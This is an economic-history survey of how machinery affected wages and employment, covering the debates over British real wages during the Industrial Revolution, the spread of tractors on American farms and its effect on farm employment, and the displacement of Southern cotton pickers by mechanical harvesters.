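Capitalists saved about a fifth of their income. The equation gives investment of 7.6 percent of national income with Allen's income shares for 1800 and 9.3 percent with his shares for 1840. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as the workforce and its productivity combined, so from then on wages could rise in line with output per worker. In Allen's account, the rise in profits that accompanied stagnant wages also financed later wage growth.

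Allen gave his model the path of total output and the division of income in 1770 and 1860, including a fall in labour's share of national income from 68 to 58 percent. The model then reproduced the stagnation of wages and the date of the upturn, which supports the mechanism. It is not evidence that labour's share fell, because that fall was an input. It also cannot show technological unemployment, because it takes the number of people in work from historical estimates and sets their wage at whatever one more worker would add to output.

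### Two price indices, two results

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer estimates of output by Broadberry and colleagues. He found that Allen's method should have given a rise in output per worker of 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, not 46. More importantly, he used two measures of real wages. The real consumption wage, which is pay divided by the prices of what workers buy, measures their standard of living. The real product wage, which is pay divided by the prices of what the economy produces, measures what labour costs employers relative to what they sell.

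A simple example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a worker makes goods worth 100 shillings a month and earns 60. Half the economy's output is cloth and half is food, but workers spend all their pay on food. Forty years later, output per worker has risen by 40 percent and pay by 12 percent. Cloth has become 40 percent cheaper and food costs the same, so output is on average 20 percent cheaper.

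| | At the start | Forty years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, at constant prices | 100 | 140 | +40% |
| Average price of output | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Money value of output per worker | 100 | 112 | +12% |
| Pay | 60 | 67.2 | +12% |
| Real consumption wage | 60 | 67.2 | +12% |
| Real product wage | 60 | 84 | +40% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | none |

Workers produce 40 percent more and can buy only 12 percent more, yet their employers' share of income has not grown. The gains have gone to buyers of cloth. An economist who compared the consumption wage with output per worker would wrongly conclude that labour's share had fallen from 60 to 48 percent (60 × 1.12 ÷ 1.40), with a large shift of income to profits.

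British prices moved similarly. Between 1801 and 1840 the price of British exports fell by 44 percent relative to the price of imports, largely because cotton goods became so cheap. Many of the people who benefited lived abroad. The table gives Crafts's results alongside Allen's estimates of labour's share.

| Year | Output per worker | Real consumption wage | Real product wage | Labour's share (Crafts) | Labour's share (Allen) |
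|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 | 60.7% | 49.9% |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 | 65.3% | 47.4% |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 | 167 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

The choice of price index accounts for most of the difference. If Crafts had used consumption wages with his own output figures, labour's share in 1840 would have been 51.3 percent, close to Allen's 49.0.

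Crafts is right that labour's share requires the product wage, since the share compares pay with the value of what workers produced. But Allen had also checked his result in money terms, which requires no price index, and found that labour's share fell from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. That check depends on an older estimate of national income, drawn partly from tax records. Gregory Clark thinks that property owners evaded more tax in 1801 than this estimate allows for. If so, the estimate understates property income in 1801 and exaggerates the later fall in labour's share. Allen answers that estimates of national income made at the time gave similar totals.

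Allen's own later work supports Crafts on this point. According to Crafts, Allen used social tables, in which contemporaries listed the number of families in each class and their incomes, to calculate that labour received 56.6 percent of national income in both 1798 and 1846. Capital's share rose from 25 to 33 percent while land's fell from 18 to 10, so capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landlords.

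Crafts's income shares weaken Allen's mechanism as well as his figures. With those shares, the saving equation gives investment of 7.6 percent of national income in 1800 and 7.3 percent in 1840, although actual investment was rising and reached about 11 percent in the 1830s and 1840s. Allen estimated the saving rates from his own income shares, so re-estimating them from Crafts's might improve the fit. But by Crafts's figures, landlords and capitalists together received a slightly smaller share of national income in 1840 than in 1800, so they must have begun to save a larger fraction of their income for some other reason.

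Crafts attributes low wages to slow productivity growth. Output per worker rose by only 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, so workers could not have gained much however income was divided. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 percent of workers. Crafts estimates that steam power added just 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830.

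Crafts and Allen agree that workers' living standards lagged behind output for much of the period. Even in Crafts's figures, the consumption wage rose by 27 percent between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44 percent. They disagree about who received the difference.

### The competing wage series

Crafts and Allen used the same pay data, which the economic historian Charles Feinstein compiled in 1998. Clark's figures for money wages are nearly the same as Feinstein's, but he used a different price index. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares the results. Feinstein, Allen and Clark all find that real wages stagnated until 1815. From then until 1851, real wages rose by 21 percent according to Feinstein, 25 percent according to Allen and 51 percent according to Clark.

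Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the price of bread. Feinstein and Allen use recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality was set by law. Clark infers bread prices from wheat prices, arguing that the two should have moved together and that where they did not, the quality of bread must have changed. Allen replies that the difference could also be explained by cheaper milling, more competition, and the end in 1757 of a system in which magistrates set generous mark-ups for bakers. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, mainly because Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse. Allen's reading seems the better one. On rent, however, Allen adopted Clark's figures as an improvement on Feinstein's.

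Historians who start from daily pay have to guess how many days a year people worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf avoided this by collecting the pay of men hired by the year. By their estimate, as Crafts reports it, real income rose by 35 percent between 1780 and 1840, nearly as much as output per worker. They believe people in the industrial period worked more days a year than historians had assumed, so part of that income was payment for extra work.

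Each of these estimates leaves out something that matters for technological unemployment. Feinstein's averages cover only people who had jobs. Clark's daily rates stay the same when a man finds work on fewer days. Humphries and Weisdorf's series uses yearly contracts, which protected men from the winter layoffs that threshers suffered, so it misses the workers most at risk. All of them also measure individual pay, not family income.

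Two rough calculations show how much this could matter. The first assumes that men lost 5 percent of their working time in 1780 and 10 percent in 1840. The second assumes that a wife who had earned a third of her family's income by spinning lost all of those earnings and found no other work, while her husband's pay grew at the rate in each series.

| Source of wage series | Rise in real pay, 1780–1840 | With more unemployment | Income of a family that lost its spinning |
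|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | +12% | +6% | −25% |
| Allen | +18% | +12% | −21% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% | +28% | −10% |
| Clark | +46.5% | +39% | −2% |

Even on Clark's figures, this family would have been slightly poorer after sixty years. The example is a severe one, because many women found other work and children near the mills could earn wages. Its unemployment figures are only illustrative. But the dispute over whether wages rose by 12 or 46 percent has little bearing on families who depended on a trade that disappeared.

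Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that there was no mass unemployment in this period, since employment grew in many industries. That may be true of men, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with reports from parishes in 1834 that there was too little work for women.

### Population, war and the price of food

The machines arrived during an exceptional rise in population. Crafts puts its growth at 0.36 percent a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.13 percent a year over the next half-century. He estimates that growth this fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820 in the older economy, but they actually rose by 12 percent.

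Crafts and Mills (2022), in *Considering the Counterfactual*, estimate that before 1760 the English population could grow by 0.4 percent a year without lowering real wages, and afterwards by 1.5 percent. Technology may therefore have kept workers from becoming much poorer even while their pay stagnated. The estimate does not separate the effect of machines from that of trade, farming or other changes after 1760.

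When Allen removes population growth from his model, wages follow output closely and the pause disappears, because the country no longer has to equip and house so many new workers. But population grew about as fast after 1860, and wages rose anyway. Allen concludes that population growth was necessary for the pause but could not have caused it alone.

Bad harvests and the wars with France raised food prices up to 1815. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept them high until Parliament repealed the laws in 1846. Food made up 73.5 percent of a worker's spending in Allen's index and clothing only 8 percent, so halving the price of clothes would have lowered the cost of living by only 4 percent. Allen regards the wars and the Corn Laws as incidental because his model fits without them. But he supplied the model with the country's actual output, so its fit doesn't prove that the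 wars and the Corn Laws had little effect.

The 1840s, which included both the repeal of the Corn Laws and a railway boom, are a partial test of whether cheaper food raised wages. Consumption wages rose by 17 percent in that decade and product wages by 18 percent. If cheaper food had been the main reason, consumption wages should have risen faster than product wages, because food is a larger share of workers' spending than of national output. Repeal may have helped, but these figures suggest that something else was raising pay.

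### New tasks and bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain the effect of machines on wages by dividing production into tasks. Automation transfers tasks from people to machines, which lowers labour's share of income. It also raises output, which can increase the demand for people in the remaining tasks. Wages rise only if the second effect is larger than the first.

Suppose production consists of 100 equally valuable tasks, people do 60 of them, and output per worker is 100. Pay is then 60. If machines take over ten of the tasks, labour's share falls to 50 percent, and output per worker has to reach 120 to keep pay at 60. If it reaches only 110, pay falls to 55. New kinds of work can reverse this loss by replacing older tasks that machines did. If people again do 60 of the 100 tasks, pay is 60 percent of the new output per worker.

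Acemoglu and Johnson point out that cheap yarn had created work for weavers, but the power loom did not do the same for spinners because machines already did the spinning. They argue that new tasks for workers became important only with the railways of the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850, when factories hired more people for design, repair and clerical work.

Crafts gives evidence that new work came earlier. According to Allen's social tables, the share of families in the lower middle class rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. If labour's share of income also stayed roughly constant, new tasks were probably offsetting much of the automation well before 1850. These tasks would not have helped weavers who lacked the skills for them, such as bookkeeping or engine repair.

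Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers need bargaining power to benefit from new technology. Before 1832 fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had left another local mill. Average weekly pay in the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 108 in 1820, and real pay in the factories barely rose between 1820 and 1850 despite large gains in productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson also draw on E. P. Thompson's account of how the factory ended weavers' freedom to choose their own hours and work alongside their families.

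These wage figures are weak evidence of employers' power. Almost all of the fall in average cotton pay came from the collapse of handloom weavers' earnings, while factory workers' money wages stayed at about 120 pence. Even in a competitive market, a mill owner has to pay only what his workers could earn elsewhere, however productive his machines are. The timing also fits the argument poorly, since average wages began to rise in the 1830s, decades before most working men could vote. The argument is more convincing about working conditions, because wage indices don't measure how much control people had over their day.

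### When average pay began to rise

Real wages rose little until well into the 1810s by Clark's figures, and until the middle or late 1820s by Feinstein's or Allen's. Acemoglu and Johnson find wide agreement that growth was steady from the mid or late 1830s. Workers therefore waited at least forty years, and perhaps more than sixty, after the spinning machines of the 1770s for sustained growth in real wages. Someone who started work at 15 in 1775 was 55 in 1815 and 75 in 1835. Only Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates of yearly incomes suggest a shorter wait, and men may have earned part of the increase in those incomes by working more days.

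This delay does not directly measure how long technological unemployment lasted, because war and population growth would have held wages down even without the machines, and workers whose trades had not changed could also wait decades for better pay. The upturn does not show that displaced workers recovered either, because the average rises when badly paid people retire or die. However, if weavers were 5 percent of all workers and earned a third as much as the others, their complete disappearance would raise average pay by only about 3 percent. Real consumption wages rose by 35 percent between 1830 and 1860, so most of the increase must have gone to people in other work.

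## Tractors and farm employment in the United States, 1910–1960

British handloom weavers lost their trade within about a generation once their numbers began to fall. American farm work shrank more slowly, but it employed far more people. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, count 12.1 million farm workers in 1910, about a third of the American work force. Farm employment fell by almost half over the next fifty years, while the national population nearly doubled.

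### What the tractor replaced

In 1918 American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules, which pulled ploughs, cultivators, harvesters and wagons. By 1960 they had fewer than 3 million, and more than 4.5 million tractors. Tractors saved labour in the field because one driver could cover more ground in a day. They also saved the labour of feeding and cleaning the animals, which had to be done whether or not they had worked.

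The animals also took up land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that a grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Between 1880 and 1920, working farm animals ate the produce of roughly 22 percent of all cropland harvested, as well as grazing on pasture. In 1915 it took 93 million acres of cropland to feed the country's working horses and mules, including those in cities and mines. By 1960 it took only 5 million. Farmers could use the freed land to grow food for people, which kept some labour on the land but also added to the supply of crops and pushed down their prices.

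### Why it took fifty years

Manufacturers sold gasoline tractors from 1902, but most farms did not own one until the 1950s. The figures below are Olmstead and Rhode's.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 65% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 97% |

The second column rises much sooner because larger farms bought tractors first. Many tractor owners also ploughed their neighbours' fields for a fee, so some farms gave up horses without buying a tractor.

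Early tractors were too limited to replace a team of horses. They weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds and could plough or drive a threshing machine, but they could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton. Ford introduced the small, cheap Fordson in 1917. In the mid-1920s International Harvester brought out the Farmall, which stood high enough to pass over young plants, and from 1932 rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. Until these improvements spread, a farmer who bought a tractor usually still needed horses. As late as 1940, about four-fifths of farms with tractors also kept working animals. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, finds that tractors spread quickly in the few tasks that suited them, but were adopted more widely only after more general designs became available.

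Olmstead and Rhode use state data to estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent. Tractors also increased farm size, because farmers who bought them often took on more land to cover the cost. Growth in farm size explains only about 8 percent of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960, and the fall in tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explains another 22 percent. Most of the remainder is a trend over time, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute largely to better machines and better information, though it could include anything else that changed nationally over those years.

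The real price of horses also more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and feed prices fell too, so farmers had less reason to replace them with tractors. Breeders responded by raising fewer foals, and most existing animals worked into old age.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, give more weight to wages. Real farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half between 1930 and 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors for the same work, so they remained a reasonable choice while labour was cheap. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers always choose the most profitable mix of horses, tractors and labour, using actual wages and prices and their own estimates of tractor quality. The model closely matches the actual spread of tractors, although many earlier studies had concluded that farmers were too slow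 to buy them. It predicts about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and a much larger shortfall if tractor quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

In this model the price of horses makes hardly any difference, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's values to match the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only its fit in the years between is a test. Still, wages are a good explanation for why tractors spread so quickly in the 1940s, when their price was about the same as in the 1920s.

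Displaced workers can slow a machine's spread by accepting lower pay, as Irish linen weavers did. Brownstone (2024), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, tested this in an experiment covering 342 Indian villages. Some villages got training and cheap rentals for a device that sows rice directly, which removes the need for women to transplant seedlings by hand. Demand for transplanting labour fell by 7 percent and the piece rate by 6 percent. Farmers who had not adopted the device then had less to gain from it. If American farm wages responded similarly, early tractor adoption delayed some later adoption.

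### How much farm labour the tractor saved

Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of labour a year.

According to government estimates for the years up to 1944, farmers spent 940 million fewer hours a year on field work than in 1917–21 and 760 million fewer on looking after animals, or 1.70 billion fewer in all.

They calculate how many more hours the 1959 crops would have needed with 1944 methods. Work before the harvest would have taken 1.55 billion more hours, and they attribute three-quarters of this saving to tractors. They then add the further fall in time spent on animal care and subtract the extra time spent repairing tractors, for a total saving of 1.74 billion hours. They leave out the 2.12 billion hours saved at harvest, even though many of the new harvesting machines relied on tractors.

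At 2,000 hours a year, 3.44 billion hours is the work of 1.72 million people. That is equal to 24.3 percent of farm employment in 1960 and 27.3 percent of its fall since 1910.

The estimate is conservative. If tractors accounted for all the savings before harvest and a quarter of those at harvest, the total would be 4.35 billion hours, or about 35 percent of the fall in employment at 2,000 hours per worker. Farm workers usually worked fewer hours than that in a year. At 1,700 hours, the low and high totals correspond to 2.0 million and 2.6 million workers, or 32 and 41 percent of the fall. Even at 41 percent, other causes, such as harvesting machines, better seed, trucks and better-paid jobs elsewhere, would account for more than half of the fall.

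These are estimates of labour saved, not of workers displaced. If a farmhand left for a shipyard in 1942 and the farmer then bought a tractor because he could not find a replacement, the hours saved count towards the 3.44 billion even though the tractor displaced no one.

### Why people had to leave a slowly shrinking occupation

Olmstead and Rhode's percentages imply that farm employment fell from about 13.4 million in 1910 to 7.1 million in 1960, or 1.3 percent a year. Ordinary exits of 3 percent a year would have been more than enough to produce that decline.

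American farm workers probably left farming at a rate of more than 3 percent a year. French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, linked individual men's census records and found that 31.7 percent of those who farmed in 1910 had other work by 1920. That is about 3.7 percent a year, not counting deaths and retirements. The true rate may be lower, because linking sometimes confuses two men with the same name, and some men later returned to farming.

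But the exit rate describes only the people already in an occupation. Suppose 30 of 1,000 farm workers leave each year and 13 jobs disappear. That leaves 17 openings for newcomers. If 30 farm children come of age each year and want to farm, 13 of them have to find other work.

Farm families had more children than this, and French finds that in 1910 farm workers had nearly half a child more than the average man. If 45 young people come of age for every 30 workers who leave, 28 of them have to look for work elsewhere. Fifteen of the 28 would have had to even if no farm jobs had disappeared. Young people had therefore been leaving farms for towns long before the tractor, and the loss of jobs roughly doubled the number who had to leave.

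The fifty-year average also combines two different periods. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, total hours worked on farms stayed about the same from 1910 to 1930, then fell by 76 percent between 1930 and 1970, or about 3.5 percent a year. An exit rate of 3 percent a year removes only 70 percent of a workforce in forty years, even if no one joins. Farms could have cut hours by 76 percent without pushing anyone out only if they had taken on almost no young people for forty years.

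Farms took on young people, so older workers either left farming early or did less farm work. Steckel and White find that by 1954 almost half of farm operators also had paid jobs off the farm, and more than a million worked at those jobs for over 200 days a year. Hired hands had far fewer days of work than before, mostly at harvest, because tractors had replaced much of the steadier work. Some were probably underemployed, which a count of farm workers would not show.

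Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2022), in *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, find that the young also did much of the adjusting outside the United States. In their data from many countries, nearly half of the decline in farm employment came from a smaller share of each new generation going into farming, rather than from people leaving it during their lives.

Porzio and colleagues think schooling was a large part of the reason, because it gave young people skills that paid better outside farming. They support this with evidence from education reforms. At fixed prices, more schooling would explain 40 percent of the decline. That share halves when prices and wages can adjust, because farm pay rises when fewer young people farm, and this keeps others in farming. A shortage of places on farms would also keep young people out, so the difference between generations is not in itself evidence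 that they preferred to leave. Slightly more than half of the decline came from changes within generations that had already started work.

### Farmers, hired hands and their sons

French's study is the best evidence on what happened to people already working on farms. He compares men in counties where the value of farm machinery per acre rose quickly between 1910 and 1920 with men in counties where it rose slowly. He uses the ruggedness of farmland over distances of about ten metres as an instrumental variable, because larger machines worked badly on broken ground. Ruggedness was almost unrelated to farm productivity in 1900, before tractors, but clearly related to it by 1920. It had no detectable effect on whether non-farm workers changed occupation, so it was probably not a proxy for general local economic conditions.

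Faster mechanisation pushed hired labourers out of farming. Hired labourers were about 10 percentage points more likely to move to other occupations in a county where machinery growth was one standard deviation above average. The effect on farmers and their families was about a quarter as large and not statistically significant. Farmers who stayed produced more per person, even after French deducts the cost of land and machinery.

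The labourers who left farm work were no less likely to have a job in 1920. On average, they moved to better-paid occupations, but those in highly mechanised counties went into worse-paid occupations than those elsewhere. They were also no more likely to move away, so they may have competed with one another for the same local jobs.

French estimates that machines caused at most 9 percent of moves out of farming between 1910 and 1920. About 32 of every 100 farm workers in 1910 had left farming by 1920, so machines pushed out no more than 3 of them.

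Mechanisation also affected the next generation's wages. By 1940 farmers' sons earned about 16 percent more for each standard deviation of extra machinery growth in their home county. The sons of men who had left farming in more mechanised counties earned less than the sons of men who had left it elsewhere. Wages were also more unequal among sons from counties with smoother land and more machinery, with more men at both the top and the bottom.

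The evidence on displaced labourers' pay is weaker than the evidence that machines displaced them. French observes who left farming but not why, so the men who left mechanised counties may already have been less able workers. They were just as likely to be literate, but literacy is the only measure of ability in the 1910 census. White and literate men were also easier to link between censuses, so the results are weaker evidence about Black farm workers in the South. Most farms had no tractor in 1920, so the study covers early mechanisation of all kinds. The First World War also raised demand for food during the decade studied.

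French also models the whole economy to compare gains and losses. In the model, the new machinery leaves 84 percent of people better off over their lifetimes and 16 percent worse off. The losses add up to 11 percent of the total gains, so the winners could have compensated the losers several times over. A fifth of the losses fall on children. However, the model assumes that everyone has a job, and it ends before the 1930s, when many people could not find one.

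### The farm crisis and the Depression

American farmers' income before expenses fell from $17.9 billion in 1919 to $13.9 billion in 1929 and $6.4 billion in 1932. Olmstead and Rhode think that the land freed from growing horse feed almost certainly lowered crop prices and contributed to farmers' difficulties.

Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Stiglitz and colleagues (2012) argue in *Sectoral Imbalances and Long Run Crises* that rising farm productivity was the underlying cause of the Great Depression, because farm workers could not move to other jobs.

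Their model has two sectors, farming and manufacturing. When workers can move freely, they leave farming until farm pay equals manufacturing pay minus the cost of moving:

farm wage = (1 − f) × manufacturing wage

Here f is the cost of moving, including retraining and finding a home and a job, as a share of the manufacturing wage. If farm productivity rises, food becomes cheaper, some workers move to manufacturing, and everyone is better off.

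If people cannot afford to move, or there are no jobs to move to, higher productivity makes farmers poorer. Suppose output per worker rises by 10 percent, no one leaves, and the price elasticity of demand for food is 0.5. To sell the extra output, farmers have to accept a price about 17 percent lower, so their income falls by 9 percent. They then buy fewer manufactured goods. If manufacturing wages don't fall, factories lay off workers, who spend less on food.

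Net migration from farms slowed in the 1930s. The share of Americans living on farms fell from 29.9 to 24.8 percent between 1920 and 1929, but by only 1.4 percentage points in the 1930s. Between 1931 and 1934, about 700,000 more people moved to farms than left them. Farmers had most of their savings in land, buildings and equipment, whose value had collapsed, and there was little work in the cities.

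Lower food prices moved money from farmers to the people who bought food. Delli Gatti and colleagues argue that total spending still fell, because farmers had to cut their spending at once, while city families, unsure whether cheap food would last, increased theirs more slowly. Farmers were also poorer on average, so they had been spending more of each dollar, and rural bank failures made it harder for them to borrow. This argument is convincing for a few years but less so for a whole decade, which would have given city families time to adjust.

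A gradual rise in farm productivity would not have made prices collapse after 1929 without a sharp fall in demand. Farm output in 1931 and 1932 was only slightly higher than in 1929, yet the prices farmers received fell by 56 percent. Delli Gatti and colleagues suggest that prices fell suddenly because farmers had been storing crops in the hope of higher prices and then had to sell. But people had left farms in large numbers throughout the 1920s, so the loss of city jobs probably trapped the rest on the land. The fall in gross farm income also accounted for only about a sixth of the fall in national income, in money terms, between 1929 and 1932.

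The trap therefore better explains why the Depression was so deep and long than why it began. Even if something else caused the crash, millions of people who could neither earn a living on farms nor leave them would have slowed the recovery. Their low wages also kept horses competitive with tractors, and the number of tractors grew little in the early 1930s.

Delli Gatti and colleagues think the Second World War ended the trap. War factories and the armed forces took people off farms, and a net 6.4 million left between 1942 and 1944. Wartime savings and government help for veterans then paid for homes and training in the towns. They point out that Argentina, which stayed out of most of the war, recovered more slowly. But the war raised demand and moved workers at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

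### Where the labour went

Most of the people who left farming went into manufacturing and services. Steckel and White attribute the movement of more than eight million workers to mechanisation, including combines and mechanical pickers as well as tractors. That is more than the entire net fall in farm employment up to 1960, so it is best treated as an upper estimate.

"Engines of Growth", by Steckel and White, estimates that the United States would have been 8 percent poorer in 1954 if it had still farmed with the power technology of 1910. The estimate counts saved labour as a gain, which assumes that the people released had other useful work. Most of them had such work by 1954, but many did not in 1932.

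Tractor factories provided some of the new jobs, and by 1939 they employed more wage earners than the rest of the farm equipment industry. Far more new jobs came from industries that had little to do with farming. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's list of job titles and estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paying factory and clerical jobs. Since then, more of it has been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, poorly paid services.

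That timing helped people leaving farms in the 1940s and 1950s, since many of the new jobs did not require a college education. But Autor and colleagues count jobs and do not trace who filled them. A farmer's daughter could train as a typist more easily than a fifty-year-old farmhand. Researchers in Norway can follow the same people over time, so evidence from there is more informative about young women leaving farms.

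The South was the last region to switch to tractors. In 1940 only 3.6 percent of farms in the states from Kentucky to Mississippi had a tractor, compared with 44.7 percent in the northern Plains and neighbouring states. Cotton growers still needed people to pick the crop by hand, and a planter who let his workers go in spring might not have found enough at harvest.

In the 1950s, after the national economy had recovered, the economist Theodore Schultz and others found that farm workers still earned well below what people with similar education earned in other sectors. Steckel and White interpret this gap as a sign that people had not left farming as fast as machines reduced the need for them. The adjustment was still incomplete forty years after the first tractors, even though jobs were plentiful in the cities.

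## The mechanical cotton picker in the United States, 1948–1964

Southern cotton growers were slow to replace mules with tractors partly because they still needed people to pick the crop. The first picking machines went on sale in 1948, and within twenty years that need had largely disappeared. Millions of workers, many of them Black Southerners, left the cotton fields for good. Economists have long disagreed about whether the machines pushed them out, or whether better jobs drew them away and growers bought machines to replace them.

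### Why cotton was the last major crop

In 1946 machines harvested about 90 percent of the land planted with small grains and almost none of the cotton. A cotton plant's bolls, the pods that hold the fibre, ripen at different times over two or three months, and the fibre starts to lose quality as soon as a boll opens, so pickers had to go through each field two or three times. Buyers paid more for white, clean fibre, so a machine that collected leaves and dirt with the cotton lowered the crop's value.

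The brothers John and Mack Rust built the most promising cotton picker of the 1930s, but it lacked some key features, and the Depression hurt its chances. In 1936 a Mississippi newspaper conceded that the machine seemed practical but wanted it "sunk into the Mississippi River" because so many people were already out of work (Heinicke 2002, *Second Emancipation*). International Harvester announced a working picker in 1942, but wartime limits on steel delayed production until 1948. Its machine ran moistened, barbed spindles through the plants to pull out the ripe cotton.

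The mechanical picker suited some regions much better than others. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse*, compare the costs of machine and hand picking per pound of cleaned cotton, including the value lost when machines left cotton behind or picked it dirty. In 1949 machine picking cost 6.9 cents in the West, against 13.1 cents by hand. In the states around the Mississippi Delta it cost 9.4 cents, against 11.8 by hand. In the Southeast it cost slightly more than hand picking, at 11.1 cents against 10.7. Western fields were large and flat, and the dry climate gave machines far more working hours each season.

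Many Delta planters kept their hand pickers even though machines were cheaper, because until the late 1950s they needed the same families to thin and weed the next crop. Some also felt obliged to their workers and let machines take over only as people left. Once chemicals could control the weeds, southeastern growers switched to machines quickly. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) reports that the machine-picked share of the southeastern crop rose from 10 to 90 percent in nine years. The same rise took about sixteen years for the country as a whole.

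In the twelve states that Grove and Heinicke study, the amount of cotton picked by hand fell by about 9 percent a year between 1949 and 1964, or roughly three-quarters in all. If 3 percent of pickers had left each year and no one had joined, 63 of every 100 would have remained in 1964, with work for only about 24. The other 39 must have left for better work or lost their jobs to machines.

### Pushed out or drawn away?

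People who lived through the change disagreed about whether machines displaced workers. A tenant farmer in Mississippi recalled that machines arrived around 1950, and that people who had once picked the whole crop were soon picking only the ends. Planters in the Delta insisted in 1954 that machines had not displaced a single family. In South Carolina, 75 to 100 growers bought machines in 1950 in case they ran short of workers, but continued to have the crop picked by hand.

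Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79 percent of the reduction in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. The historian Donald Holley, using a similar method in a 2000 book, attributed 60 percent to wages and 40 percent to machine harvesting. Grove and Heinicke concluded instead that most of the decline came from a fall in growers' demand for pickers.

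Their main clue is pay. If factory jobs had drawn pickers away faster than machines replaced them, growers would have had to raise pay to keep the rest. But between 1949 and 1964 the real piece rate for picking fell by 31 percent, about twice as much as the price of cotton. Growers feared a labour shortage throughout these years, with some reason, because real picking pay had more than doubled during the Second World War. If pay was still close to that peak in 1949, it was probably still at least a third above its pre-war level in 1964.

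Daily earnings could have fallen less than the piece rate, because yields rose by 81 percent and a person can pick faster in a heavier crop. But Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, report only a slight rise in picking speed in Arizona, so daily earnings there probably fell too.

Growers also recruited more workers, which could have lowered pay even without the machine. Planters in the Mississippi and Arkansas Deltas brought in more than 300,000 temporary workers from Mexico between 1948 and 1964, according to the conference paper *'Somos Amantes Del Trabajo'*. But extra workers would have increased the amount of cotton picked by hand. When pay and hand picking both fall, the main cause must be lower demand for pickers.

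### How much of the decline the machine explains

Machines, cheaper cotton or government limits on planting could have reduced demand for hand pickers. Grove and Heinicke separate these causes using yearly data for twelve states from 1949 to 1964. They exclude Texas and Oklahoma, where many growers used a different machine that stripped the whole plant.

They estimate two equations. The first relates growers' demand for hand picking to pickers' pay, the cost of machine harvesting, the previous year's cotton price, yields and government programmes. The second relates the supply of pickers to their pay, the availability of other farm work, and wages outside farming both in the state and in the main state to which its people moved. Because no one recorded hours of picking, they use the amount of cotton picked by hand as a substitute.

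As a check, they estimate a single equation that links hand picking directly to all the outside causes. The table gives the estimated share of the average yearly decline in hand picking due to each of three of these causes, under both versions.

| Version | Cheaper machine harvesting | Higher wages outside farming | Lower cotton prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equations, yields affect demand and supply | 47% | 4% | 3% |
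| Two equations, yields affect supply only | 10% | 26% | 4% |
| Single equation | 56% | −7% | 9% |
| Single equation, adjusted for events in each year | 65% | −4% | 17% |

The shares do not add up to 100 percent because rising yields created more picking, which offset part of the decline, and because the table leaves out government programmes. A negative share means that higher non-farm wages appear to have increased hand picking. That makes little sense, and Grove and Heinicke think it arises because those wages rose in the same places as yields, making the two effects hard to separate.

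The machine's share falls to 10 percent if yields are assumed to affect only the supply of pickers, as Peterson and Kislev had assumed. The versions that let yields affect demand are more believable, because growers need more labour to pick a heavier crop. Yields were rising while machine costs were falling, so a demand equation that ignores yields understates how much work the machines took away.

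That version also helps explain Peterson and Kislev's 79 percent. Wages outside farming account for 26 percent of the decline and machines for 10, so wages make up nearly three-quarters of the two effects combined, but the two together explain only about a third of the decline. Peterson and Kislev's figure therefore doesn't mean that 79 percent of lost picking jobs ended because the pickers had found better work. Their data also begin in 1930, eighteen years before commercial machines went on sale, so they had to estimate the cost of machine picking in those years by assuming that it moved with other prices. Grove and Heinicke suggest that better jobs may well have been the main cause of the decline in the 1940s.

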